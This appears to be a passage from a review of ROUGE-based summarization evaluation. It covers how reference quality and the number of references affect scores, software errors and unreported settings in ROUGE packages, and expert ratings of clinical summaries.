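*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* suggests that earlier studies asked for overall preferences, which can favor fluent writing even when content is missing. This is plausible for the comparisons by Pu and colleagues, but it isn't a full explanation. The human win rates of 66% to 90% also come from overall rankings, and the crowd workers in Zhang and colleagues' study put the references below Instruct Davinci on every quality, even though they rated each one separately. Rating informativeness and faithfulness separately may have led the workers in the 2026 study to give content more weight in their rankings, but that study didn't test this.

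Length is also unlikely to explain readers' preferences. GPT-3's CNN summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but Goyal and colleagues found that differences in length correlated only weakly with differences in votes (0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC). Zhang and colleagues kept lengths equal in their paired comparison. In the 2026 study, the human summaries were shorter than the models' and were still rated more informative.

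The quality of the references explains much of the disagreement between ROUGE and readers. The references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum were taken from news pages, and readers clearly preferred language-model summaries to them. When people wrote new summaries for the purpose, readers liked those about as much as the models' summaries. Several of the 2026 datasets use references that people wrote to inform a reader who hadn't seen the source, such as the EU's official summaries of its laws.

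But in 2023, even good human-written references only tied with the models' summaries, so the source material probably matters too. A model can do well on a short news article by staying close to the opening, but long documents are harder. When the 2026 researchers divided the scientific papers into three groups by length, the human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. The models' summaries were slightly more coherent for the short papers, but the human ones were more coherent for the long papers.

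The judges also differed. Even experts can agree very little when summaries are of similar quality. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports an average agreement of 0.044 among its own researchers, who compared GPT-3.5 with smaller systems. In the 2026 study, Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.70 for every quality and dataset, partly because the researchers admitted only workers who agreed with a specialist and later excluded those who drifted too far from the others. Such a group is good at applying one standard consistently, but its ratings don't show what the 620 rejected candidates or ordinary readers would prefer.

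In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), headache specialists compared a colleague's summary with three by language models, without knowing who had written which. They preferred the colleague's summary in 26 of 50 cases, about twice as many as random choice would give. But their ratings of the colleagues' summaries did not differ significantly from their ratings of Claude Sonnet's.

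### The reference as a standard

A system can lose ROUGE points by writing a summary that readers think is better than the reference. This happened with the news datasets CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and it can happen in other genres too. In *References Matter*, student raters usually scored language models' summaries above human references for texts of several genres.

The 2026 results don't give us more reason to trust ROUGE, even though people wrote the better summaries. None of the study's evaluations used ROUGE, and even a good reference is only one way of wording a summary. Annotators liked the freelance writers' summaries and Instruct Davinci's equally, but the writers copied an average of two words in a row from the article, while the model copied twelve. A candidate that copies heavily will share few phrases with a reference that paraphrases, even if both cover the same facts.

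The same problem can put human writers at a disadvantage. *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) scored human reviewers' and models' summaries of scientific papers against summaries from peer reviews. The models got slightly higher ROUGE scores, partly because the reviewers used more of their own words. The paper warns against concluding that the models were better, because the writers' different aims affect both the scores and the judges' preferences.

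Changing the kind of reference can reverse the ranking. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, human summaries got higher ROUGE scores than language models' summaries when the references were other human summaries of the same paper. When the papers' abstracts were the references, the human summaries scored lowest, apparently because their writers had reworded the abstracts more.

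Switching to metrics that need no reference doesn't always remove the bias. Goyal and colleagues scored the same systems with several such metrics, and none matched the crowd workers' ranking on both datasets. Two faithfulness checkers scored GPT-3 below the fine-tuned Pegasus on CNN articles, though the researchers rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. The checkers' developers had used reference summaries as examples of correct text, so the checkers had learned to favor the style of those summaries.

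ROUGE is more useful when all the systems have had the same exposure to the references. On CNN/DailyMail, Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L wrongly ranked fine-tuned systems above language models. Among the language models, however, a clearly higher score usually meant better human ratings. ROUGE can therefore help compare two prompted models even on a dataset where it is misleading for comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one.

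## Scoring the same summaries against different references

Two good summaries of the same source can share almost no words. In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over print two human summaries of one set of news articles about US military aircraft crashes. One writer gave an overview, saying that such crashes are more common than people might think and that only those with major damage or deaths get wide media coverage. The other listed the crashes by year and type of aircraft ("four F-16s, two F-14s, three A-10s"). Each text has 50 words, and they share only "crashes", "one", "in" and "and". The ROUGE-1 of one against the other is 2 × 4/(50 + 50) = 0.08. This pair had the lowest overlap of the 20 that Harman and Over compared, but a system that wrote like the first writer would score badly if the dataset contained only the second writer's summary.

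*References Matter* measures how much such accidents affect ROUGE. It uses three datasets that have several human summaries of each document.

| Dataset | Documents | Human summaries of each | Average length in tokens | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles | 11 | 43 | 16 older systems, 4 language models |
| GUMSum | 48 texts in 12 genres | 5 | 52 | 4 language models |
| DUC 2004 | 489 news articles | usually 4 | 12 | 4 language models |

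The language models are Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 3 billion. The DUC summaries are short because the contest limited them to 75 characters.

The researchers first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L was 0.29 on SummEval, 0.27 on GUMSum and 0.25 on DUC 2004. In *Not too long do read*, researchers' one-sentence summaries of the same scientific paper had an average ROUGE-L of 0.22 against each other, barely above the 0.20 of the language model Gemma 3. A ROUGE-L of 0.25 can therefore be a normal score for a competent human writer.

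Scores also varied widely between writers. The gap between the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 for a SummEval article averaged about 35 points among the human summaries and less than 20 among the outputs of all the systems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human summaries were scored against one fewer reference. The human range also includes the original CNN/DailyMail highlights, which probably widened it, since they scored below nearly every system against the ten newer summaries.

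### Taking the maximum or the average

When a document has several references, the software combines the scores into one by keeping the highest, as Lin proposed, or taking the average. The table shows ROUGE-1 for three candidates under both rules, with "police killed the gunman" as reference A and "officers shot the attacker dead" as reference B.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Maximum | Average |
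|---|---|---|---|---|
| police killed the gunman | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| police shot the gunman dead | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| police officers killed shot the gunman attacker dead | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The maximum gives a higher score to the first candidate, which agrees completely with one writer. The average gives a slightly higher score to the second, which partly agrees with both. The maximum also depends more on a single reference. Without reference A, the first candidate's score falls from 1.00 to 0.22 under the maximum, but only from 0.61 to 0.22 under the average.

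The table omits a step in Lin's software, which drops each reference in turn, takes the candidate's highest score against the rest, and averages these maxima. If a candidate scores 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 against three references, the maxima are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, and the final score is 0.53. This makes comparisons between people and systems fairer, because a human summary from the reference set can only be scored against the other references, and systems would otherwise have one more.

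Under the average rule, a perfect score is impossible unless all the references contain the same words equally often. In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, Schluter (2017) illustrates this with one set of articles from DUC 2004. A single reference had around 60 different words after stemming, and all the references together had about 160, of which 136 could earn only partial credit. In the table above, the third candidate is an ungrammatical list of the two references' words, yet it scores 0.72, the highest average that any text can reach against them. The references themselves score 0.61 each.

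Schluter also looked for a lower ceiling that a good summarizer might reach, and found none that holds across datasets. When one DUC 2004 human summary was the candidate and the other three were the references, ROUGE-1 was 0.40 and ROUGE-2 was 0.09. A program that could see the references and picked the article sentences that best matched them reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.51. Even this program's score depended heavily on the dataset. It reached 0.64 on Wikipedia articles, with summaries of 335 words, and 0.84 on court judgments, with summaries of 805 words. (These scores use recall with a fixed length limit.)

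Schluter calls the human score "a sort of upper bound" for systems that write their own sentences. But such a system could score higher by choosing words that many writers use, so the human score is more useful as a point of comparison. A system with a ROUGE-1 of 0.45 on DUC 2004 would outscore the human writers, but that wouldn't show that its summaries were better.

### Ranking the systems 100 times

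Researchers usually care about how systems rank, and large differences on single documents might cancel out in the average. To test whether they do, *References Matter* drew a fixed number of references at random for each document, scored every system against them and ranked the systems by their average scores. It repeated this 100 times and calculated Kendall's tau between each pair of rankings. The summaries never changed, so any difference between two rankings came from the references.

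The table shows the average tau with one reference per document. METEOR is a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms, and BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings.

| Metric | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
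| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The 20 systems on SummEval form 190 pairs. With ROUGE-1, two rankings based on different references ordered about 47 of these pairs differently on average, compared with 20 for BERTScore. The two least similar ROUGE-1 rankings had a tau of −0.04, so they were practically unrelated.

On DUC 2004, however, ROUGE was almost perfectly stable and did better than BERTScore. The paper suggests this may be because the summaries are very short. The gap between systems also matters, because a large gap is harder to reverse. With all references, the four language models' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.48 on DUC 2004 but only from 0.36 to 0.38 on SummEval. Small gaps also explain BERTScore's poor result on GUMSum, where all four models scored between 0.902 and 0.904.

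DUC 2004 also has far more documents. Random differences between references affect the average score less as the number of documents grows, with the error shrinking roughly in proportion to the square root of that number. The full CNN/DailyMail test set has 11,490 articles, so this error should be about 11 times smaller there than on SummEval's 100, and published rankings on the full set are probably more stable than the table suggests. But a larger test set doesn't reduce the effect of faults that most of the references share, such as disconnected bullet points.

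Harman and Over found that averaging had the same effect when people did the scoring. At DUC 2001, one judge scored the coverage of the same 50-word summaries against two different references. The two scores differed by an average of 48% of the higher one, so changing the reference matters even when a person decides what counts as a match. But the systems' typical scores over 20 sets of articles with one set of references had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores using the other. In 2003, with 30 sets of articles, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90, even though the judges changed too.

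Using more references also made the rankings more stable. With the maximum rule, ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references on SummEval to match the stability of BERTScore with one. The average rule worked better, and with four or more references ROUGE-L was more stable than BERTScore.

The figure of 5 to 10 references is probably too low for anyone collecting new ones. The researchers drew from only 11 summaries per article, so larger draws overlapped heavily. Two draws of five share about 2.3 references on average, and two draws of ten share at least nine. That overlap alone would make the rankings more similar, whatever the metric.

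*References Matter* recommends metrics based on language models when only one reference is available, with METEOR as a compromise that takes less compute. But a stable metric is not necessarily a good one. Ranking systems by the length of their summaries would give a tau of 1.00, because length doesn't depend on the references. BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval with one reference, yet it generally agreed less with the experts' ratings of individual summaries than ROUGE did.

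### Students' ratings of the GUMSum summaries

The GUMSum texts have the advantage of covering more than news. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated nine summaries of each of the 48 documents, five by people and four by language models, without knowing who had written which. The table shows the average ratings from 1 to 5 and how often the students picked a summary as the best or worst of the nine. If they had picked at random, each summary would have been chosen 11% of the time. The ROUGE-1 scores use all five references and the maximum rule.

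| Writer | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Informativeness | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.450 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.440 | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 0.435 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| People | – | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% |

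The paper reports that the language models typically scored higher than people, but the differences are small and inconsistent. In the 16 comparisons between a model and the human average, the model scored higher in nine, lower in six and the same in one. People scored higher than Qwen and Llama on faithfulness, and higher than GPT-4o and Llama on informativeness. Claude was the only model that scored at least as high as people on every quality.

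GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1, two points ahead of Claude, but the students rated it lowest for coherence and informativeness, though highest for faithfulness. With only four models, this ranking is weak evidence for or against ROUGE.

The summary-level correlations, which use more data, were weak or absent for all the metrics. They were lower on GUMSum than on SummEval, where the older systems made more obvious mistakes. Nearly all the GUMSum ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little variation for any metric to predict. The result suggests that ROUGE isn't useful for choosing the better of two good summaries, but it doesn't show whether ROUGE is useful for identifying a bad one.

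Adding references consistently raised the summary-level correlations on SummEval. On GUMSum it made no difference or lowered them slightly, so a shortage of references was probably not the main problem there.

### More references, from people or language models

More human references help most when there are few documents. Lin found that using four references instead of one raised ROUGE-2's correlation with coverage from 0.69 to 0.79 on the 100-word summaries of sets of articles from DUC 2003, which had about 30 judged summaries per system. ROUGE-1's correlation stayed at 0.58. On that year's 10-word summaries, with 624 per system, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.96 with one reference and 0.95 with four.

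It is not clear how many references are enough. Lin's 2004 workshop slides cite two studies of how many summaries it takes before the content that people consider important stops changing. One found that it takes 40 to 50, the other at least five. At the $4 per summary that freelance writers earned in the 2023 news study, even five new references per article would cost $2,000 for 100 articles and about $230,000 for the full CNN/DailyMail test set.

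Language models can write references much more cheaply. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to reword each existing reference in ten ways, for example by changing the sentence structure, using synonyms or making the language more formal. On SummEval, this improved the correlation with expert ratings for almost all the metrics and qualities tested, including ROUGE.

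Adding reworded references helps with the paraphrases that ROUGE usually misses. Adding "officers killed the attacker" as a second reference next to "police killed the gunman" raises the maximum score for "officers shot the attacker dead" from 0.22 to 2 × 3/(4 + 5) = 0.67. But rewording doesn't change which facts a reference includes, so no rewording of the list of aircraft crashes would match the other writer's overview. Tang and colleagues also warn that rewording technical terms could make references inaccurate in fields such as finance and biomedicine.

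They used the maximum rule, which worked better than the average in their translation tests. For most of the metrics, averaging gave a lower correlation on single Chinese-to-English sentences than using a single reference. The maximum rule may not have the same advantage for summaries. All the references for a translation should mean the same thing, so a candidate needs to match only one of them. Human summaries differ in content, so a close match with one of them may only mean that the system made the same unusual choices as its writer.

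A model can also write a new reference directly from the article. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two-sentence references written by Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 models with about 70 billion parameters each. The table shows the system-level Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and existing human ratings. The CNN/DailyMail and XSum ratings come from the 2023 study of ten language models and two fine-tuned systems.

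| Quality and ratings | Original reference | Qwen reference | Llama reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, CNN/DailyMail | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Informativeness, XSum | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Informativeness, SummEval | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Coherence, CNN/DailyMail | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Coherence, XSum | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Coherence, SummEval | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The largest gain was for informativeness on XSum, where the original references were especially poor. The gain may have come from better references, or it may have come from style, because a reference written by a language model resembles other language models' summaries and so raises their ROUGE scores. The raters in the 2023 study often preferred such summaries, so this bias would also have improved the correlation. SummEval's rated systems include none of these newer language models, and the gain in informativeness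 there was small. The printed values are consistent with 15 systems, which form 105 pairs, so the new references put only two to four more pairs in the right order.

*References Matter* also reports that summaries by different language models resembled each other more than summaries by different people did, especially in meaning and sentence structure. Five references from language models would therefore cover fewer of the acceptable ways to summarize a text than five from people.

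Models related to the one that wrote the reference may also have an advantage. Xu and colleagues expected this, so they averaged the scores against the Qwen and Llama references when they compared 19 small models. But newer Qwen and Llama models were among the 19, and averaging can't remove an advantage that both families have over models from other developers.

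## Errors and unreported settings in ROUGE software

Two researchers can get different ROUGE scores for the same summary and reference because the software has settings that change the result, and many versions of it contain errors. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) found that most papers don't give readers enough information to know how the scores were calculated.

### What papers report

Grusky searched about 100,000 language-processing and machine-learning papers and found 2,834 that calculated ROUGE. A paper counted as reproducible if it named its software and settings, named software that has no settings, or came with code that appeared to include the complete ROUGE evaluation. Only 20% of the 2,834 papers met this standard, while 35% named their software and 5% listed their settings.

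Of the papers that named their software, 76% (755 papers) used a package that gave wrong scores in Grusky's tests. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used such packages, assuming that papers that named no software used them at the same rate.

Grusky contrasts the 20% with the 39% of psychology studies that replicated in a large project. But the psychologists repeated the experiments, while Grusky only checked whether papers gave enough detail and did not run their code. *AllSummedUp* (Herserant and Guigue, 2025) cites a closer comparison, a study of language-processing research in which only 14% of exact reproductions succeeded.

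### What the settings change

Grusky used Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, as the standard for testing other ROUGE software. To measure the effect of each setting, Grusky scored Lead-3 with ROUGE-1.5.5 on about 13,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, starting from F1 without stemming and changing one setting at a time. The table shows how much the score changed, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
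|---|---|---|---|
| Apply stemming | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Remove common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
| Remove sentence splits | 0 | 0 | −11.17 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | 0 | 0 | −3.44 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average gap between the top five systems* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming makes "kill" and "killed" match, which raises the ROUGE-1 of "police kill the gunman" against "police killed the gunman" from 0.75 to 1.00. Grusky suspects that about half of published scores use stemming.

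Removing common words (stopwords), by contrast, lowers Lead-3's score. "Officers shot the attacker dead" shares only "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 falls from 0.22 to zero. The result also depends on which words the software removes. The original list has about 600, including the names of days and months.

Sentence splits matter only for ROUGE-L, which Lin designed to compare texts sentence by sentence. Suppose the reference is "Police killed the gunman. Nobody else was hurt." and the candidate has the same two sentences in reverse order. With the splits, every word matches and ROUGE-L is 1.00. Without them, the software treats each text as one long sentence. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts is four of the eight, so the score is 0.50.

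Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a widely used package, offers both versions. Its "rougeL" score ignores sentence splits, while "rougeLsum" treats each line break as the end of a sentence. If the summaries have no line breaks, rougeLsum doesn't split them unless the user turns on a separate option. Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, includes Google's package in its evaluation software, which returns both scores by default.

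It is easy to ignore sentence splits by mistake when computing ROUGE-L. In a forum post, *Facebook/bart-large-cnn has a low rouge score on cnn_dailymail*, a user got a ROUGE-L of 30.0 for BART, whose published score is 40.90, and traced the problem to ignored sentence splits. The same mistake may partly explain why BRIO's ROUGE-L is 44.57 in its own paper but 31.4 on CNN articles in the GPT-3 study by Goyal and colleagues, although the two scores also come from different sets of articles.

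Lead-3 scores much higher on recall than on F1 because its summaries are longer than the references. Grusky thinks some authors may mistakenly report recall instead of F1 because the "R" in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented", but doesn't count how many do.

A setting does less harm if researchers apply it to every system they compare. Copying scores from papers that used different settings is a bigger problem. The published ROUGE-1 scores of BART and Pegasus are nearly equal, at 44.16 and 44.17, but according to Grusky, Pegasus's score appears to include stemming and BART's does not. If stemming added as much to BART's score as it did to Lead-3's, BART would be ahead by about 1.7 points. BART's evaluation is also hard to repeat because files2rouge, the package its developers apparently used, later turned stemming on by default.

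### Errors in the packages

Many researchers use other packages instead of ROUGE-1.5.5. Some run the original program for the user, and others calculate ROUGE with new code. Grusky tested 17 of these packages on the same Lead-3 summaries. Only one gave correct results throughout, and it comes with a faulty version of the same name.

The table shows the percentage of individual summaries that the four most cited faulty packages scored incorrectly. Several packages have the same name, so Grusky adds initials to tell them apart. A dash means the package doesn't offer that score.

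| Package | Papers citing it | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 with stemming | ROUGE-L with stemming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS/rouge (Microsoft) | 221 | – | 100% | – | – |
| rouge-score (Google), rougeL | 183 | 0% | 97% | 14% | 98% |
| rouge-score (Google), rougeLsum | same package | – | 0% | – | 19% |
| BZ/pyrouge | 125 | 46% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| PT/rouge | 70 | 98% | 100% | – | – |

The 76% of these papers that used faulty software therefore may not all have reported wrong scores. BZ/pyrouge always applies stemming, so its scores are wrong only if the user wanted them without stemming. Google's package is correct without stemming if the user chooses rougeLsum. About 300 of the 755 papers cite one of these two packages, and many of their scores may be correct. The percentages also count every difference from the original program, however small, and Grusky doesn't report the typical size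 of the errors.

Some errors are visible in a package's own documentation. The page for PT/rouge includes an example in which a 44-word summary has a ROUGE-L precision of 0.528, or 19/36. The summary contains 36 different words, so the software apparently counted repeated words only once when measuring length. ROUGE-1 precision in the same example is 28/44, which uses the full length. The developer warns that results may differ slightly from those of the original program.

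A developer's own check isn't always enough. Ganesan (2018) reports in *ROUGE 2.0* that the package's ROUGE-N scores were identical to the original program's. Grusky found that at least 93% of ROUGE 2.0's individual scores were wrong, even after changing its unusual default for common words. The two may have tested different versions or settings, or Ganesan may have checked too few examples to find the errors.

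### A recall-weighted score by mistake

MS/rouge, the most cited of the faulty packages, is the usual choice for scoring image captions. It calculates a version of ROUGE-L that gives recall more weight than precision. With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (R + β² · P)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, but MS/rouge uses 1.2. For a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.30, F1 is 0.40 and F1.2 is 0.43. Using 1.2 instead of 1 raises Lead-3's ROUGE-L score by 1.21 points, more than twice the average gap between the top systems.

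Grusky traced the value to a confusion between two options of the original program. One, normally set to 1.2, belongs to ROUGE-W, a variant that gives extra weight to consecutive matches. The other sets the balance between precision and recall. A comment in the code attributes the value to a discussion with Hovey, one of Lin's co-authors.

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) discloses the choice, giving the formula and stating that β is "usually set to favor recall". Caption scores from this package can be compared with each other, but not with ordinary ROUGE-L F1. The error inflates scores only where recall is higher than precision, although Grusky writes that it inflates scores in hundreds of papers. If precision and recall in the example are swapped, F1 is still 0.40 but F1.2 falls to 0.38.

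When an image has several reference captions, the formula in the caption paper also takes the highest recall and the highest precision separately, even if they come from different references. Suppose a four-word caption contains all of a two-word reference, and an eight-word reference contains all of the caption, with the words in the same order. The caption's F1 is 0.67 against each reference, but its combined score is 1.00.

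### How Lead-3 reached 73.89

Grusky showed how far faulty software can raise a score by presenting Lead-3 as a new "model" called Rogue-3. On the CNN/DailyMail test set, the faulty software raised Lead-3's ROUGE-1 from 40.34 with the original program to 73.89. BRIO, the best of the five published systems in the comparison, had 47.78. Lead-3's ROUGE-2 rose from 17.55 to 55.80 and its ROUGE-L from 36.58 to 73.89.

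Grusky scored the same summaries with AJ/pyrouge, a popular package that mistakenly treats every character as a word, using its default settings. Two English texts share far more letters than words, whatever they are about. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the paraphrase "officers shot the attacker dead" and the irrelevant "the weather is lovely today" both have a ROUGE-1 of 0.22, because each shares only "the" with the reference. When the software counts letters instead of words, the paraphrase scores 0.46 and the sentence about the weather scores 0.50.

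Reviewers would probably question a jump of more than 30 points. Smaller errors are more dangerous because a gain of one or two points from stemming or F1.2 looks like normal progress.

### Correct scores and good summaries

Fixing the software would make scores comparable between papers, but it would not make ROUGE a better measure of summary quality. Even the original program, working as Lin intended, gives "the gunman killed police" a ROUGE-1 of 1.00 against the reference "police killed the gunman".

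Differences between packages also can't explain most of ROUGE's disagreement with human judges. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* recalculated the scores of all the systems it compared instead of copying them from different papers, and ROUGE-1 still failed to rank close pairs of systems as people did.

Herserant and Guigue could not exactly reproduce published correlations between ROUGE and the SummEval ratings, because the earlier paper didn't specify whether all the references were used or how they were combined. Gehrmann and colleagues had already listed this as a choice that authors often don't report. The table shows the Spearman correlations for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

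| Quality | ROUGE-1, published | ROUGE-1, repeated | ROUGE-2, published | ROUGE-2, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Fluency | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Informativeness | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The missing details changed some of the numbers considerably, especially for ROUGE-2 and fluency. But all the correlations are weak in both versions, so the conclusion about ROUGE is the same.

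### Packages and papers since 2023

Two of the most cited packages have had no new release since Grusky tested them. Google's was still at version 0.1.2, from July 2022, in mid-2026, and PT/rouge was still at version 1.0.1 in October 2026. Anyone who installs the latest release therefore gets the code that failed the tests. Google's package had about 797,000 weekly downloads in May 2026, according to depscope, a site that tracks software packages, though automated systems probably account for many of them. The value of 1.2 has also spread to newer software such as aac-metrics, a package for scoring descriptions of sound recordings, which uses it as the default for ROUGE-L and credits the original caption code.

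*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that 62.6% of those using ROUGE gave no implementation details. The remaining 37.4% is close to the 35% of papers in Grusky's review that named their software, although the two studies used different criteria. Most of the 110 papers appeared at the same conference as Grusky's, so their authors could not have responded to it.

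We don't have a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, and the failed reproduction by Herserant and Guigue is only one case. Evaluations of AI agents have similar problems. *Rollout Cards* (2026) examined 50 code repositories and found that different reporting rules could change task success rates by up to 24.6 percentage points.

Reporting the ROUGE setup takes little space. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023), which could reproduce only one published result to within half a ROUGE point, names the package and version it used for its own scores. Readers also need to know whether stemming was used, how sentences were split and how multiple references were combined. When comparing systems, it is safest to collect all the summaries and rescore them with the same software and settings.

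## Clinical and biomedical summaries rated by professionals

A doctor may prescribe the wrong drug if a summary of the patient's record leaves out an allergy. Medical summaries therefore need judges who know the subject, but these judges have little time. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* used a version of ROUGE that penalizes long summaries, because not enough clinicians could be found to rate the texts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

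### What an omission or a reversal costs

Suppose the reference summary of a hospital stay is "Admitted with pneumonia and treated with azithromycin. Allergic to penicillin. CT showed no pulmonary embolism. Discharged home on day four." The table shows the scores of three candidate summaries against this 20-word reference.

| Candidate | Words | Matches | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference without "Allergic to penicillin" | 17 | 17 | 0.92 |
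| The reference without "no" | 19 | 19 | 0.97 |
| Lung infection treated with azithromycin. Penicillin allergy. Scan ruled out a lung clot. Went home after four days. | 18 | 6 | 0.32 |

A doctor relying on the first candidate could give the patient penicillin, and one relying on the second might treat a blood clot that doesn't exist. The third candidate is safe but has by far the lowest score.

These errors lower the score even less in longer summaries. Leaving the same three words out of a 310-word summary would lower a perfect score only to 0.995. Omitting the allergy can also raise the score. If a short reference doesn't mention the allergy, a candidate that copies the reference word for word scores 1.00, and adding "Allergic to penicillin" lowers the score to 0.92.

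### Six models and 30 patients

Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six language models summarize the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had undergone abdominal CT scans. The records were 2,000 to 4,600 words long. The prompt asked for what a radiologist needs when describing the scan, such as complaints, medical history and laboratory results.

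Eighteen radiologists with 1 to 17 years of experience judged the 180 summaries. Three of them read each summary and agreed on a rating from 1 to 5 for each quality. "Relevance" meant how well the summary answered the request, and "completeness" was similar to informativeness. The table shows the average ratings, ordered by ROUGE-1.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | Relevance | Completeness | Conciseness | Coherence | Grammar | Free of hallucinations |
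|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 3.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 4.43 | 4.70 | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.37 | 3.57 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 4.73 | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3.20 | 4.20 | 4.33 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.34 | 3.27 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.32 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 3.17 | 3.57 | 4.53 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 60% |

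ROUGE-1 and the radiologists' relevance ratings rank the models in almost the same order. Only Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.2 3B swap places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Yet Borisov and colleagues conclude from these results that automatic metrics are "poorly applicable" to their task.

One of their reasons is that any summary is shorter than the record, which keeps its overlap with the record low. This lowers every model's score, so it doesn't by itself prevent ROUGE from ranking the models. Their better reason is that ROUGE gives one number, while the experts rated each quality separately and the models' order changed from one quality to the next. ROUGE-1 puts 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the experts for relevance, but 12 for completeness and 11 for grammar.

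It isn't clear which text the researchers compared the summaries with. Borisov and colleagues write that they could compare them only with the source record because no ideal summaries existed. But in an earlier pilot study from the same Moscow research center, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) report that three clinicians and a radiologist wrote reference summaries for all 30 records. Both studies apparently used the same 180 summaries.

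The scores fit the pilot's account better. If they are F1 scores, a summary would need about 700 words, all matching, to reach 0.38 against a 3,000-word record. The difference matters because comparing summaries with the full record would mostly reward length.

The two papers also have different model names for five of the six columns, although the average ratings in each column match. The pilot's names seem more plausible because the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, then has the lowest relevance rating. The correlation of 0.94 doesn't depend on the names, as long as the scores and ratings in each column belong to the same model.

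The pilot also clarifies the last column of the table. Borisov and colleagues define a hallucination score of 1 as meaning that a summary contains invented content, so the best model would have invented something in 90% of its summaries. In the pilot, a summary got 5 points if it had no hallucination and 1 point if it had one. The same model averaged 4.6, which means that 90% of its summaries had no hallucinations.

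### Why six averages prove little

The close match between ROUGE-1 and relevance is probably not pure chance. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, and only six of those rankings match the experts' ranking at least this closely. But Borisov and colleagues calculated five metrics and collected ratings on six criteria, so there were 30 chances to find a close match.

The ranking is also uncertain. The top two relevance ratings, 3.83 and 3.80, differ by the equivalent of one point on one summary. With 30 patients, each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the experts' ratings can't reliably separate the three best models. Both the ratings and ROUGE do separate those three from the two worst.

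Averages also give little information about the individual summaries a doctor reads. Vasilev and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the metrics and the experts' ratings, apparently with all 180 summaries pooled.

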